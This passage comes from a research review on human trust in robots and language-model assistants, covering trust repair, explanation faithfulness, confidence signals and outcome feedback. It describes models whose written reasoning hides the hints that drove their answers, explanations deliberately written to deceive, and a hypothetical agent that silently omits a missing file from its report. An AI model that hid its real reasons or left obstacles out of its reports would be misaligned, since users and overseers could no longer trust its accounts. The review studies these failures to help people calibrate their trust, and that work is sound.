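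People who heard what the robot had learned followed its advice significantly more often than those in the other two groups, mainly its advice to go in without the gear. They also made significantly more correct decisions. Since everyone got the same scripted recommendations, the earlier equations imply that these people followed more of the robot's right advice. They also followed more of its wrong advice only if compliance rose more than correct decisions did. Across all three groups, people still got only about 29 of the 45 decisions right.

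All three robots learned, so the experiment tested the effect of describing an improvement, not the effect of improving. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare robots that learn with robots that don't, and have half of each kind tell people that they are learning. If people trusted the robots that only claimed to learn as much as the ones that did learn, the claims would be misleading.

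### People who get better at using the robot

Trust may also recover because the person improves while the robot stays the same. In the 2017 analysis of 105 people who worked with the faulty scout robot, Wang and colleagues compared people's trust after each of the three missions with their behavior during that mission.

| Correlation with reported trust | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
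| Share of correct decisions | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Compliance | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Correct decisions accounted for about 7% of the differences in trust after the first mission and 29% after the third. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on knowing when the robot is right than on believing that it is right. Trust was highest among participants who caught a mistake and then followed the next correct call. The other participants reported about the same trust however they responded.

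The correlations can't establish that good decisions rebuilt trust. The analysis combined all four explanation groups, so some of the correlation may come from the difference between people whose explanations helped them and people whose explanations didn't.

People who followed the robot's first recommendation in a new mission had reported more trust at the end of the previous mission than those who did not. If trust recovers after an error, the recovery may therefore affect at least the next decision.

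### Enough trust for the task

The experiments above mostly measure success by how close trust comes to its starting level. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that teams should instead "satisfice" trust, which means keeping it good enough for the task at hand. Both the trust a team needs and the trust it has change during a mission, even when nothing has gone wrong. A firefighter may trust a robot to search an empty building but not to decide whether to leave a stranded person behind.

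No single level of trust suits every task. The cadets' cut-off for following a "safe" call was 78%, but it would have been about 93% if the time penalty for an injury had been 600 seconds instead of 180. A cadet who correctly believed that a call was 85% likely to be right would have had enough trust to act on it with the 180-second penalty, but too little with the 600-second one. With the longer penalty, an apology that persuaded the cadet to go in anyway would have done harm.

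Webb and Hunt describe three ways a team can respond when its trust in a robot doesn't match the task. It can raise trust, by repairing it or building it up. It can reduce trust, if the robot is becoming less suited to the task. It can also change the task to require less trust, usually by giving a person more control. For example, if the team doubts the camera's reports, someone could drive the robot and look for themselves.

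Webb and Hunt recommend three steps before a mission: asking people how far they trust the robot, teaching them how it makes decisions and where it is likely to fail, and agreeing on when it must hand a decision to a person. In an emergency there may be no time for this, and people have to work immediately with machines they have never used. They then rely on what researchers call swift trust, a provisional trust based on things like the reputation of the fire service that supplied the robot.

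During the mission, the team would need to know how much people trust the robot without stopping to ask them. Webb and Hunt suggest estimating trust from behaviour, such as where people look or how closely their movements match the robot's. Estimating trust is the hardest part of the plan, because a system could misclassify carelessness as healthy trust and do nothing about it.

How much trust a team needs is also unclear. In the firefighting game, average trust ended at 6.21 out of 10 among players whose robot had said only that it was busy. Webb and colleagues treat this as an incomplete recovery, but it may have been all the team needed. The players couldn't put out some of the fires without the robot, so they had to keep calling it however little they trusted it. To find the level of trust at which people stop cooperating, an experiment would have to let them refuse the robot's help and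 finish the job another way.

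## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT justify both the right and the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions. People's average rating of how well the explanations justified the answers was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

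The scout robot's software copied values from the model that had chosen the recommendation into fixed sentences, so the robot could not report a suspicious conversation that its microphone had not picked up. But a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the answer.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

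Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, and so had evidently used the hint, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

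Those figures apply to two models from early 2025 and to influences the researchers had planted, so they are not a general rate of faithfulness. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) still warned against treating written reasoning as a record of how a model reached its answer, citing studies in which correct reasoning was only loosely correlated with correct answers.

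Many users assume that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine took its responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had arrived at its answers. Palod and colleagues asked people whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 57% of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek R1 had written before answering. They said yes for 83% of the explanations that a different model had written afterward to justify the answer, although that model had played no part in producing it.

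An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the person can check it. A valid proof, for example, shows that an answer is right, whatever led the model to it. Faithfulness matters more when the person cannot check the explanation. The scout robot's partners, for instance, had to trust its report of what its microphone had picked up.

### Effects on right and wrong answers

Three experiments measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers with and without explanations. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along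 with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. For this last study, the table uses the explanations that argued only for the answer.

| | Right answers accepted, without and with an explanation | Wrong answers accepted, without and with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |

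In each experiment, acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. The explanations may have helped people tell the two apart slightly, but the evidence is weak. The difference in Mishra and colleagues' experiment could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40), and Kim and colleagues reported no significant difference between the two increases. The experiments give good evidence that explanations make people agree with a language model more often, but it is unclear whether they also make people better at spotting its errors.

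People in Kim and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers more often than right ones even without explanations. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more likely. They also set the share of wrong answers in all three experiments, so the results concern how people respond to a model's errors, not how often they would meet such errors in ordinary use.

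Agreeing with a model more often can improve decisions when the model is usually right. Mishra and colleagues' participants judged 62% of the cars correctly when they saw only the overall recommendation, but would have reached 75% by always following it. They overrode the advice on about 30% of cars, and two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, mainly because people rejected good advice less often.

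In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants used GPT-4o's predictions to decide whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the predictions more often (*p* = 0.03), but their decisions were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did not improve accuracy either, and people took longer to decide after reading them.

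Explanations can do more harm when they are written to deceive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after feedback from an AI. When the AI labelled a false headline as true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and a misleading explanation written by GPT-3 added another 0.32. When the AI labelled a true headline as false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

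Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may arise because an honest explanation can do little to change the rating of someone who already holds the correct view. Among people who read misleading explanations, those who said they knew more about the topic believed the false headlines slightly more.

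### Confidence that does not reach the reader

The scout robot's confidence statements worked because its confidence dropped when it was wrong. Language models have a similar but weaker internal signal. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The study then showed people only the model's written explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

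They compared the two using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The scout robot's confidence would score 1 in the one town for which its values are known, because every wrong call there had lower confidence than every right one.

| Model and task | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence in the answer |
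|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The explanations therefore did not convey most of the information that the models had about their own errors. In another experiment, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence stating how sure the model was.

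People responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of a model using such phrases only when its internal confidence was low, by selecting the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy better. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so nobody had worked with a model that hedged this way.

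But their decisions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who replaced the model's answer with their own were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. They also had no safe fallback, such as asking an expert, comparable to the protective gear in the scout robot experiments.

Even if a model reported its confidence perfectly, many of its errors would go unflagged. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks in a 2024 study. It also gives an example of a model whose confidence is accurate on average but separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, that model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

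People may also follow advice more often because of a cue that is unrelated to its accuracy. Some of Mishra and colleagues' participants saw GPT-5.1's overall recommendation along with what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed it more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but did not change their behaviour when they saw a disagreement. Across all the cars, seeing the separate assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75% and of wrong advice from 58% to 64%.

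People reasonably took agreement as a good sign, since two independent sources that agree are usually more reliable than one. Their failure to react to disagreement is more worrying, because disagreement between sensors exposed the scout robot's errors. But disagreement didn't predict errors in the car experiment, so that experiment can't show how people would respond after learning that disagreement does predict them.

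### Reasons a person can check

A language model's explanation can expose a wrong answer if it contains a mistake that the reader notices. In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

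The evidence that links to outside sources helped is more reliable, because the researchers could add them to or remove them from the same answers. When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Half of Theta's answers were right, so the share of correct final answers rose from 44.5% to 52.6%. Explanations alone raised it only to 47.7%, and explanations with sources raised it to 51.5%.

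These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of sources from language models. People opened at least one source on only about a quarter of the questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though more careful people may also have been more likely to click. Explanations may discourage checking. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, but only 28% did if there was one.

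The clearest benefit from a language model's explanations appeared in a test of verbal logic. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose ten questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. They counted an error as corrected only if the person rejected the wrong answer and chose the right one.

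| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89% | 48% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68% | 36% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each possible answer | 55% | 35% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, and the group that saw them was the only one to do better than the model's own 60%. A likely reason is that the question contains everything needed to judge an argument, so readers can compare each step with the text. But readers could also check the experts' explanations, which helped much less, so this cannot be the whole reason. Each group had only 20 people, and even with the best explanations, they left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

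Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. People who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected only 16% of its errors, compared with 38% for people who saw another model's probabilities, although the differences among the groups were not quite significant (*p* = 0.055). In a separate experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. A visual pattern may be hard to check when it is described in words, but the two tasks also used different models, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

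When people can't solve a problem themselves, a model can give them arguments against its answer as well as for it. Palod and colleagues tested this on the hard science problems. People who read both sides accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% for those who saw only the answers. The researchers conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

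The study's figures do not support such a strong conclusion. People who read DeepSeek R1's full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who read two-sided explanations. Each group had only 25 people, each judging four wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers has a margin of error of about 14 points. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger test.

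The full reasoning may also have helped readers judge the answers. People found 43.5% of these texts unhelpful. They accepted only about a third of the answers that came with those texts, and judged them correctly 67% of the time. When they found the text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged them correctly 56% of the time. Confused or poorly written reasoning may therefore be a warning sign that a fluent summary could hide.

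### Feedback on outcomes

Unlike the scout robot's partners, people who ask a language model for advice often never find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it.

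| | Assistant with a helpful record | Assistant with an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | Relied on 67% of the time | Relied on 21% of the time |
| Participants received no feedback | Relied on 38% of the time | Relied on 48% of the time |

Without feedback, people did not become more sceptical after four conversations in which the assistant defended false answers. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. People mostly started with high trust and lowered it when they saw errors, instead of building trust as the assistant proved reliable.

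Feedback taught people about the assistant's record, but they could not tell from that record whether its next answer would be wrong. In the experiment with feedback, 24 people had an assistant that was right in the first four conversations and argued for a false answer in the fifth. It still swayed them significantly (*p* < 0.001).

The same limit applies to Marusich and colleagues' experiment, where people learned the right answer after each of their 20 decisions. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, and people may have learned little more than that rate from the feedback. Jones and colleagues made the problem much easier, because an assistant that is always wrong about two-option questions is as informative as one that is always right.

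### When an agent reports on its own work

An agent built on a language model may search files, write code or run tests, and then report what it did. The user needs to know whether the work is complete and whether each statement in the report is true.

Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales in 12 regions but can't find the file for one of them, so it adds up the other 11 and reports the total. If its arithmetic is correct and it describes its method accurately, a person who checks both will find nothing wrong unless they also count the regions. The scout robot's two-sensor reports had a similar weakness, because they were accurate but left out the microphone.

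None of the user experiments described here tested reports that leave out an obstacle like this. People opened linked sources on only about a quarter of questions, which suggests that such omissions would be hard to catch. Someone reading an agent's report may not even know to look for them.

Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, proposes that a coding agent should explain what evidence it used, which tests protect the change, which assumptions the developer still has to confirm and what risks remain. Melo also recommends keeping records of what the agent did and why. The proposal has not yet been tested on developers. A record that the surrounding software makes automatically could be especially useful, because it would include a failed attempt to open a file even if the language model didn't mention it.
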